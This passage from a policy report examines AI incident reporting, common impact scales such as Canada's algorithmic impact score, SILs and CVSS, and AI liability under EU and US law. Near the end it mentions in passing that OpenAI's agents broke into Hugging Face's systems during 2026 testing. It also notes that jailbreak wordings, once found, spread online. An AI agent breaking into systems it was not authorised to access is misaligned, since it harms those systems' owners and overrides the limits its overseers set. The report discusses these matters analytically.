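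Regulators can estimate how many incidents they are missing by comparing two sources. Suppose an AI tool's error log contains 60 incidents, a review of patient records finds 50, and 15 appear in both. The log includes 15 of the 50 incidents in the records, or 30%, so its 60 incidents suggest a true total of about 200. The two sources together contain only 95. This estimate assumes that the sources are independent. Both tend to include the most obvious cases, so the estimate is too low and the true total is higher than 200.

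Incident counts also need to be compared with how often a tool is used. Forty incidents in ten thousand uses is a far higher rate than forty in ten million, which is one reason the 2024 paper on monitoring recommends that governments link incident data to usage data. A national database also needs to decide in advance what counts as one incident. The July breach could count as one incident, as six days of incidents or as 700, and without a consistent rule the database's trends will be meaningless.

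### Pilots and medical devices

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish them. Its analysts can call the reporter with questions, then remove identifying details and alert the industry to hazards. The aviation regulator agrees not to use the reports for enforcement. It also waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA warns that they can't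 be used to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The number of accidents the system has prevented is also hard to estimate, because flying became safer for many reasons at once.

In the United States, manufacturers of AI medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates the devices and can act against the company. *More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. About 16% described actual harm, 66% described hazards, and 4% were near misses in which someone stepped in to prevent harm. Problems with how people used a device made up 7% of the reports, but were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself.

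The reports often lack the facts needed to learn from them, even when manufacturers file them promptly. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, 2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged that AI might have contributed to the safety issue in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell.

Confidentiality explains part of the difference, and so does how easily the person reporting can see what went wrong. A pilot who descends too early usually knows it afterwards, but a nurse who sees a low score for a patient can't tell whether the model failed, the pulse reading was wrong or the patient was unlucky. Confidential reporting for AI therefore also needs automatic logs that include the model version and inputs, so that an analyst can find the cause that the reporter couldn't see.

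Aviation's method of removing names from incident reports would suit hospitals better than frontier developers. It protects hospital staff who report incidents because there are many hospitals and thousands of nurses. There are so few frontier developers that competitors could probably identify the company from the facts of a case. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. This helps with routine problems, but a useful report on a serious incident usually contains enough detail to identify the company.

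### Fear of lawsuits

A developer's lawyers may advise against reporting because an injured person could use the report in court. The fear is reasonable, and current protections address only part of it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear in its template for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a claimant could still look for the facts the report describes.

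Protection for individuals also has a gap. Article 87 of the EU Act extends the Union's whistleblower rules to people who report infringements. It does not clearly cover an engineer who reports a near miss in which the company broke no rule, even though near misses offer lessons with the least harm. Aviation's waiver covers near misses, but it protects only against the regulator's penalties, not against private lawsuits.

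Some evidence suggests that disclosing errors leads to fewer lawsuits than lawyers expect. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so the programme may account for only part of the drop. The study does show that a large hospital system could disclose its errors without a surge in lawsuits.

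Keeping incident reports out of court as proof of fault, while leaving logs, test results and emails available to claimants as before, would be better than giving companies full immunity for anything they report. With full immunity, a developer could report a fault it had ignored for a year and leave the victims with nothing. Under the narrower rule, companies would lose protection if they reported late or left out facts they knew. Lawyers would have less reason to advise silence, and the rule would do little to weaken an injured patient's case, which should rest on what the tool did and what the company knew.

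## How impact could be measured on a common scale across sectors

A regulator that receives incident reports from both hospitals and banks has to decide which to investigate first. A triage tool may wrongly delay care for a few critically ill patients, while a lending model may wrongly refuse loans to thousands of people. A shared measure should help the regulator decide where to send inspectors and how strict a check to require. It can do both without specifying how many refused loans are as bad as one death.

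A regulator can add up counts of people, but not grades of severity, which only rank harms. A grade 4 harm is worse than a grade 2 harm, though not necessarily twice as bad. Several well-known scores do arithmetic on such grades despite this.

### Capability, failure, severity and exposure

When people call an AI system "high-risk", they often conflate four quantities. Capability is what the system can do. Likelihood of failure is how often it goes wrong in a particular use. Severity is how serious the harm is to an affected person, and exposure is the number of people the system reaches.

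Exposure and the likelihood of failure go into a simple formula, along with the chance that a failure does any harm. Severity stays apart:

people harmed = people exposed × chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm

Suppose a hospital sees 600 critically ill patients a year and its triage tool rates 1.6% of them as less urgent than they are. That is about 10 patients, and fewer are harmed if nurses catch some of the errors. If the developer then halves the failure rate and nine more hospitals of the same size buy the tool, it will underrate about 48 patients a year across the ten hospitals, so the national number of errors rises even though the tool has improved.

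Capability can affect different parts of the formula. A more capable triage model should fail less often, whereas a more capable hacking model enables criminals to do more, which can increase the severity of misuse.

### Canada's impact score, step by step

Canada's federal government already scores very different uses of AI on one scale. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for systems that make or support administrative decisions, from benefits to border management. The scoring works like this:

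1. The department answers 65 risk questions. The points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
2. It answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth at most 77 points.
3. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

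Each level brings duties. The main ones in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* were these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or a journal publication | As Level II | At least two experts, or a journal publication |
| Public notice | None | In plain language | Also explains how the system works | As Level III |
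| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board |

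Under these weights, even a very severe harm can't by itself put a system on the level where a human must make the final decision. Questions about impact, which cover health, rights, money, reversibility and duration, carry 52 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible answer to all of them would score 31% from them alone, which is only Level II, though real systems nearly always score points in other areas too.

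Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A team that has never studied how long its errors affect people therefore gets a better score than one that has found the effects are long-lasting.

Under the mitigation rule, a single point can change a system's level. A system with 49 raw points and 61 mitigation points scores 29%, which is Level II. With one more mitigation point, it scores 24.6%, which is Level I, and no longer needs a peer review. A score of 43 points, or 25.4%, falls in a gap between the published ranges for Level I and Level II.

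### Scoring a benefits system

Canada's Employment Insurance programme has generated about 300,000 recalculations of old claims a year since 2013. A machine-learning model now predicts whether each one would raise, lower or not change the person's benefit, so that staff can close the claims where nothing would change. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the points for every answer. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, and the maximum scores that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published for the older tool differ from today's:

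| Area | Maximum today | Maximum in the older tool | The benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 27 | 2 |
| System | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Decision | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Impact | 52 | 42 | 9 |
| Data | 55 | 44 | 18 |
| **Total** | **169** | **126** | **30** |

The system scored 30 out of 126 points, or 23.8%, which puts it on Level I. It earned 29 of the 46 mitigation points then available, or 63%, and got no deduction.

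The department answered no to a question about whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. A yes would have added three points and brought the score to 26.2%, which is Level II. The department would then have needed a peer review, an analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors, a public notice, and an individual explanation for anyone refused a benefit.

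Employment and Social Development Canada had answered yes for a closely related system that sorted the same kind of claims. That system was rated Level II under a still older version of the tool, although its raw score was only 27. A mistake costs a claimant the same under either answer. In the worst case, someone owed a higher benefit has their claim closed, a loss the department estimated at $300 for the median case and $900 on average.

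Most of the benefits system's points have little to do with harm. Eighteen of the 30 come from how it handles data, for example that it uses personal information and draws on several sources. The five questions about effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment contribute one point each, the lowest score available.

Departments also interpret the questions differently. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases. The department rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, explaining that staff would have less dull work and less stress, so this benefit added two points to the risk score instead of one. Good mitigation then cut the total from 54 to 46, but the system would have been at Level II either way.

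The current questionnaire handles some of this better. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added questions about which clients would suffer most, what happens to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and what proportion of clients it covers. Because of the new questions, nobody can carry the benefits system's 30 points over to the new scale. The coverage question also measures the proportion of clients rather than their number, so a system applied to all 200 of one programme's clients gets a higher answer than one applied to 300,000 of another's three million.

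The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance against the others. The report warns that misreading such measurements creates a gap between what people want from a governance tool and what it achieves. The Canadian score is a reasonable way to decide which projects get more scrutiny, but it is a poor estimate of harm. Its best feature may be that departments must publish their answers, without which outsiders could not have compared the two insurance systems.

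### Safety integrity levels

Engineers have had a scale that crosses industries since the late 1990s. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a control that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail dangerously. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the limits are as follows:

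| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

Engineers can choose a level using a "risk graph". They ask how bad the accident would be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether those people could get out of the way, and how likely the accident would be without the control. The answers lead to a level without anyone having to add severity to exposure. Process plants and machinery makers have their own versions of the standard, and carmakers use a related scale that grades severity, exposure and whether the driver could keep control.

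Software is the weak point. Engineers can test thousands of relays to measure how fast they wear out, but a program fails whenever it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly. IEC 61508 therefore recommends stricter development methods at higher levels. Following those methods is good practice, but it doesn't show that a program will fail less than once in 11,400 years. Suppliers also advertise "SIL 3" components, although the level applies to a complete safety function in a particular installation.

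Safety integrity levels (SILs) are even harder to apply to AI than to other software. A SIL needs a defined function and a defined dangerous failure. A triage tool more or less has both, but a general-purpose chatbot has neither. A failure rate per hour also assumes that the risk is about the same from one hour to the next. A chatbot may run for a million hours without helping an attacker, and then do so every time once somebody finds wording that works and posts it online.

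### Scoring software flaws from 0 to 10

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws in software, and hospitals and banks alike use it to decide what to fix first. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. Version 3.1 calculates most scores by adding two parts:

- exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × attack complexity × privileges needed × user involvement
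- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)], where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability

A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily read all the data on a server, with no password and no help from a user, has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.9. A total loss of confidentiality counts as 0.56, so impact is 3.6. The score is 7.5, which is "high" in CVSS. If the attacker first needed an administrator's privileges, one factor would drop from 0.85 to 0.27 and the score would drop to 4.9, or "medium".

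The base score is 7.5 whether the server holds psychiatric notes or a restaurant's menu. Users can adjust it for their own circumstances, but that takes work, and many just use the published figure. *Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2018) objected that people treat a measure of technical severity as a measure of risk, and that the formula had no formal or empirical justification. The second objection applies to arithmetic on grades, because the formula converts "high" and "low" to 0.56 and 0.22 and multiplies them as if they were measured quantities.

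Individual scorers are also inconsistent over time. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 59 users to rate security flaws they had rated before, and 68% gave different severity ratings the second time.

FIRST replaced the CVSS scoring formula in version 4.0, released in 2023. The new version sorts flaws into 270 groups and uses expert comparisons to rank the groups, which gives a more accurate picture of what the scores mean. It also added an optional field for danger to people, which uses consequence categories from IEC 61508 but doesn't affect the score.

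Many AI failures would get no score under CVSS, which rates the severity of software security vulnerabilities. For example, a triage tool may consistently underrate heart attacks in women without any attacker or data leak. When there is an attacker, the flaw is hard to define, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may work one time in five and has countless variants. Retraining can block one wording and leave the others working.

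### How much testing a failure rate needs

Any scale that includes a failure rate needs evidence for that rate. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

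| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Time for one hospital with 600 critically ill patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 50 | 150 | 3 months |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 years |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100,000 | 300,000 | 500 years |

A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the last claim would then need about 474,000 trials. For SIL 4, the test would have to run for 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years on one machine. Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. To show that its cars kill no more people per mile than American drivers do, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

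An AI developer can run 300,000 prompts in an afternoon, but the prompts may not be independent. If a script made them by changing names and numbers in 300 templates, the test may be worth little more than 300 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is then 1 in 100. Failures can also go unrecognised, and a grader that misses half of them doubles the bound from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. Patients arrive more or less at random, but attackers choose their inputs and keep trying new ones until something works. Testing with ordinary prompts, however many, therefore cannot establish an upper limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed.

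Engineers avoid some of this difficulty by combining safeguards. If a triage tool misses at most 1 critically ill patient in 100, and a nurse independently misses at most 1 in 100 of those, at most 1 in 10,000 gets past both. Supporting each 1-in-100 claim takes only about 300 trials without a miss. But multiplying the rates works only if the misses are independent. A nurse who has learned to trust the tool will tend to miss the same patients, so the combined miss rate may be little better than the tool's own.

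### Whether the tests measure the right thing

Running many trials doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Many were meant to test something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but lacked a clear and agreed definition of it. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

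*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, change nothing about its safety work, and report progress on safety.

Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, argues that better evaluation would help policymakers decide faster and make people more willing to use AI where it is reliable. The OECD published the roadmap on its AI policy site, but it is Tiedrich's opinion, not OECD policy. It draws on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that tests often fail to predict real-world performance, either because models get inflated scores or because test conditions differ from real ones. Both problems would make a failure rate look lower than it is.

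Standards writers have made more progress on describing impact than on measuring it. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) gives guidance on when to assess a system's effects on people and society, who should do it and what to record. It includes a template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits, and recommends repeating the assessment throughout the system's lifecycle, including after release. One clause covers setting thresholds and impact scales, but the standard is guidance for individual organisations and doesn't require a hospital and a bank to use the same ones, so their assessments may not be comparable even if both follow it.

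### A common core with sector extensions

IEC 61508 could be a model because it is a general standard with versions for particular industries. For AI, every sector could fill in the same five fields and add its own measurements.

| Core field | What the deployer records |
|---|---|
| Harm type | Physical, psychological, economic, loss of rights or equal treatment, or environmental, with a separate record for each that applies |
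| Severity | One of four grades for the worst credible outcome, with published examples for each type of harm |
| Exposure | The number of people the system is applied to in a year and the number it is likely to fail, in total and by group |
| Reversibility | Reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible |
| Confidence | High, medium or low, with the evidence behind it; "unknown" counts as low |

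Much of this exists already. The four answers on reversibility and the idea of four grades of severity come from Canada, and ISO/IEC 42005 has a list of harms to start from. The published examples would be new, and they matter most. If nobody defines "moderate", one department will use it for lost income and another for less boredom. Incident reports should use the same grades, so that a regulator can compare what a deployer predicted with what happened.

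The sector extension defines what counts as a failure and how to measure it, because a failure in triage is a different event from a failure in lending. Only the resulting number of people goes into the core, which has no field for the failure rate.

A legislature or regulator sets triggers based on the fields instead of adding them together. For example, an independent test could be compulsory wherever the worst outcome is in the top grade and irreversible. A system likely to fail more than 1,000 people a year could have to report its results by group. Low confidence could move a system up to the next stricter check, which reverses the Canadian rule on unknown answers. If a system meets several triggers, the strictest one applies, so a good answer in one field can't cancel out a bad one in another.

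### A hospital and a lender

The hospital's triage tool grades 30,000 adults a year, of whom 600 are critically ill. A laboratory tested it on the records of 5,000 critically ill patients and found that it graded 1.6% of them too low.

The lender uses a model to decide on 200,000 personal loan applications. Suppose 120,000 of the applicants would repay, and the model refuses 3% of those.

| Core field | Triage tool | Lending model |
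|---|---|---|
| Harm type | Physical | Economic; a second record covers equal treatment |
| Severity | Top grade: a patient could die | Second grade: dearer credit, or a delayed purchase |
| Exposure | 30,000 people, about 10 of them critically ill and graded too low | 200,000 people, about 3,600 of them wrongly refused |
| Reversibility | Irreversible | Likely reversible, if the applicant can appeal or borrow elsewhere |
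| Confidence | Medium: a large test on past records, with no children | Low: the lender rarely learns who would have repaid |

The confidence field shows a difference that a failure rate alone would not. A hospital eventually finds out which patients were critically ill, but a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its 3% is therefore a guess unless it lends to a random sample of them and waits. That costs money, and a lender has little reason to do it until a regulator asks.

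The extensions hold the measures that specialists need. The hospital's extension would include under-triage by age and condition, false alarms, and how often nurses overrule the tool. The lender's would include refusals by group, interest rates, and how many appeals succeed.

Ranking the two systems by a single score would depend on how their harms are weighted. If the number of people failed is multiplied by the severity grade, the lender scores 7,200 and the hospital 40. If one critically ill patient graded too low counts as much as 1,000 refused loans, the hospital scores 10,000 and the lender 3,600. The ranking reverses at 360 loans per patient, and no test can establish whether 360 is too high or too low. Under the triggers, the regulator doesn't have to settle this. The hospital needs an independent test because a patient could die. The lender has to report its results by group because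 it fails so many people, and to get better evidence because nobody can confirm its figure.

Rare catastrophes fit the design less well. For a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon, severity is in the top grade, but any number in the exposure field would be invented. The record would show top severity and low confidence, which is enough to justify the strictest check available, but a government couldn't use it to decide how much to spend on that danger compared with triage errors.

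### Who is harmed

Critics of impact scores rightly object that a single number hides who bears the harm. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, a research project on impact assessment, points out that AI's benefits and harms are rarely spread evenly, and that systems perform differently across race, gender, class and ability.

The lender's overall rate of 3% could include very different rates for different groups. Suppose 100,000 of the creditworthy applicants belong to a majority group and 20,000 to a minority. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of the majority (2,000 people) and 8% of the minority (1,600 people), the overall rate is still 3%, but creditworthy people in the minority are four times as likely to be turned away. Exposure therefore has to be broken down by group, and unequal treatment is recorded separately instead of adding a few points to another total.

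Some of the limits on breaking down the figures are legal. American lenders generally may not ask about race on an application for an ordinary consumer loan, so they would have to estimate it, for instance from names and addresses. These estimates will be wrong for many people.

Failure rates are harder to estimate for small groups. If the laboratory's 5,000 records include 30 patients with a rare heart condition and the tool grades all 30 correctly, the true failure rate for such patients could still be almost 10%. An entry of "no failures found" would be accurate but far too reassuring. The record ought to show the upper bound on each group's failure rate beside the count, even though the smallest groups will then have the most alarming figures. Pooling results from many hospitals is probably the only way to find out whether those groups' failure rates are really that high.

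Some officials will still want a single grade for a headline or a contract. The least misleading choice is the worst grade in the record for the group that fares worst, published alongside the full record. An average would obscure poor results for a small group if the system served a large group well.

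## How assurance and shared metrics bear on liability and insurance

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Test results, certificates and incident records become evidence about who should pay when someone claims compensation for an injury. An insurer can use the same information to decide what to charge for covering the risk.

### Four ways to make a company pay

Suppose a triage tool grades a man with a heart attack as routine, and he dies after waiting three hours. His widow could sue the hospital or the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. She could also sue the developer under strict product liability, which applies if the product was defective, however careful its maker was. The hospital could sue the developer for breach of contract, and a regulator could fine either of them.

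| Route | What the claimant or regulator must prove | Where standards and audits come in |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that the failure caused | A standard is evidence of what reasonable care involves |
| Strict product liability | A defect, harm, and a causal link between them | Safety rules help define a defect, and test records may reveal one |
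| Contract | A promise, a breach and a loss | The contract can name a standard or require an audit |
| Fine | A breach of a legal duty, often without any harm | Following a recognised standard can count as compliance |

Voluntary standards can matter in court even if no statute mentions them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that NIST's risk framework already has potential legal weight in the United States, because judges look at customs and standards when deciding what reasonable care requires. But following custom is not always enough. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat unfit for lacking a working radio, even though tugs commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. A developer that follows an AI standard could likewise lose in court if the standard omits a cheap and obvious precaution.

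In a liability claim, a favourable audit report suggests that the developer took care, but a report listing a fault that the developer then ignored may be the claimant's best evidence.

Her main difficulty is getting the facts. She needs to know which version of the tool graded her husband, what data it received, and whether the developer knew of similar errors, but the hospital and the developer hold all of that information. Even with the records, an expert may be able to show that the model often underrates such patients but not why it underrated this one.

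A family suing over a patient's death may be unable to prove causation even if the AI tool's error is obvious. Suppose the error delayed treatment, and prompt treatment would have raised the patient's chance of survival from 40% to 60%. Of 100 such patients who wait, 60 die, and 40 of those would have died anyway. The chance that the delay caused any one of these deaths is therefore one in three. If the court requires proof that the delay more likely than not caused the death, all 60 families lose, although the tool's errors caused 20 of the deaths.

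Contracts often favour the seller. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear the losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A large hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms, such as a maximum error rate and a right to see audit reports. The widow signed no contract with the developer, so she has to rely on negligence or product liability.

### The Hand formula

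Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the tugboat case, expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden *B* was less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the right-hand side should be the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

The hospital in the previous section has 600 critically ill patients a year, and its tool under-triages 1.6% of them, or 9.6 patients. If one in 20 of those suffers a serious injury as a result, with an average loss of $800,000, the expected loss is $384,000 a year. An alert that prompts a nurse to recheck doubtful cases would prevent half of that loss, or $192,000, and would cost $150,000 a year in staff time, so on these figures leaving it out is negligent.

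The lawyers will argue about the 1.6%. How much room they have depends on the size of the test behind it.

| Test behind the 1.6% figure | 95% confidence interval | Yearly loss the alert would prevent | Was the $150,000 alert worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 critically ill patients | 0.7% to 3.1% | $84,000 to $372,000 | Unclear |
| 5,000 critically ill patients | 1.3% to 2% | $156,000 to $240,000 | Yes, across the whole interval |

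With the smaller test, each side can hire an expert to defend a convenient rate, whereas the larger test gives both sides the same answer wherever in the interval the true rate lies. An agreed test method also settles which patients count as critically ill and which grades count as too low. But if the alert cost $200,000, even the larger test wouldn't give a clear answer. The parties could also still dispute how many errors lead to injury and what an injury is worth.

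American courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, and it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a model might cause $1 trillion of damage, and experts estimate the yearly chance at between one in a million and one in 10,000. Removing the risk would be worth between $1 million and $100 million a year. No available test can narrow the range of probabilities much, so the formula gives a developer little guidance on how much to spend on prevention.

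### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The main new liability law is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Software, including AI that runs in the cloud, counts as a product. The recitals, the explanatory notes that open the directive, treat AI providers like other manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

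A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

The rules on evidence address several of the widow's problems. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The order can require the developer to compile a new document from scattered records. The court can restrict access to trade secrets.

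The court must then presume that the tool was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The widow shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the tool is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and she need not explain how the AI works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the heart attack case, for instance, it could point out that two in three such patients would have died anyway.

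Breaking a safety rule hurts a developer more than following one helps it. A breach triggers a presumption of defect, but compliance is only one circumstance the court weighs. Meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which doesn't protect the developer from the widow's claim. The Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, and until they start she can't use a breach of them to establish a defect. She can still rely on medical device law if it covers the tool.

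Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. An old audit that mentions the defect would defeat that defence. Developers also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within their control.

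Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification after the new law's start date may bring them under it. According to the directive's recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can cause such a modification. Many existing AI products will therefore probably come under the new rules within a few years.

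Shared failure data could be powerful evidence under this law. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers, in which the EU's highest court held that devices from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The situation is similar when several hospitals use the same version of a triage tool. But all triage methods make mistakes, so a court would need to know what error rate is normal, and it can learn that only if errors from other tools are reported in the same way.

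The directive leaves large gaps. It compensates people, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have claimed under it after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves, so the thousands of creditworthy applicants whom the lender in the previous section wrongly refused would get nothing.

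EU countries also have to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished their legislation (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a country passes its law, a claimant there normally can't use the directive directly against a private company.

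The national laws will differ, although the directive is meant to produce the same level of protection everywhere. Finland won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden drafted a lower threshold for "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*, from Faegre Drinker, reports that businesses want the Commission to explain how the presumptions work.

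### The AI Liability Directive that Europe withdrew

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the law would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality for harm from AI and let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. It could have helped people the product rules don't cover, such as a victim of discrimination who has to prove fault under national law.

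Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission published the formal withdrawal of the AI liability proposal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The testing incidents of 2026 revived the argument. In a parliamentary debate in October, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and one Green member wanted it to cover testing and development. The centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act is a poor substitute for a liability law because its fines go to public funds, not to victims. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability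 framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Commission has not proposed a replacement.

### American defences for following a framework

Several American states have tried rewarding companies for following a recognised framework. Texas's AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) reports that the law requires proof of intent for algorithmic discrimination and contains several safe harbours, which limit liability for those who meet stated conditions. AlgeriaTech's *What TRAIGA Is and Who It Covers* lists protections for companies that find problems through outside feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and links them to compliance with a framework such as NIST's.

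Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the state's law, so the defence protects a company only from state penalties. It wouldn't stop an injured patient from suing for negligence, although the company could still offer its compliance as evidence of care.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and fixed the violations they found. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, and companies must comply with the new law from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). In October the rules under the new law were still in draft. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the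 Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise isn't binding.

California's SB 813 came closest to a safe harbour for certified developers. In an early version, state-designated private bodies would have certified AI developers, and certification would have helped them defend against claims for injury and property damage. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that California enacted the bill in 2026. The early version shows how such a scheme could work, but the enacted law may differ.

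At the federal level, OpenAI's plan would rule out "blanket safe harbors" and preserve liability for severe harms. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, in a markup of OpenAI's proposal, calls this a stance rather than a standard. The plan doesn't define severe harm, specify who could sue, or settle whether compliance would be a safe harbour or only evidence of due care. Khan also points out that liability usually depends on how a company behaved as well as how bad the harm was.

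### Should a certificate protect a developer?

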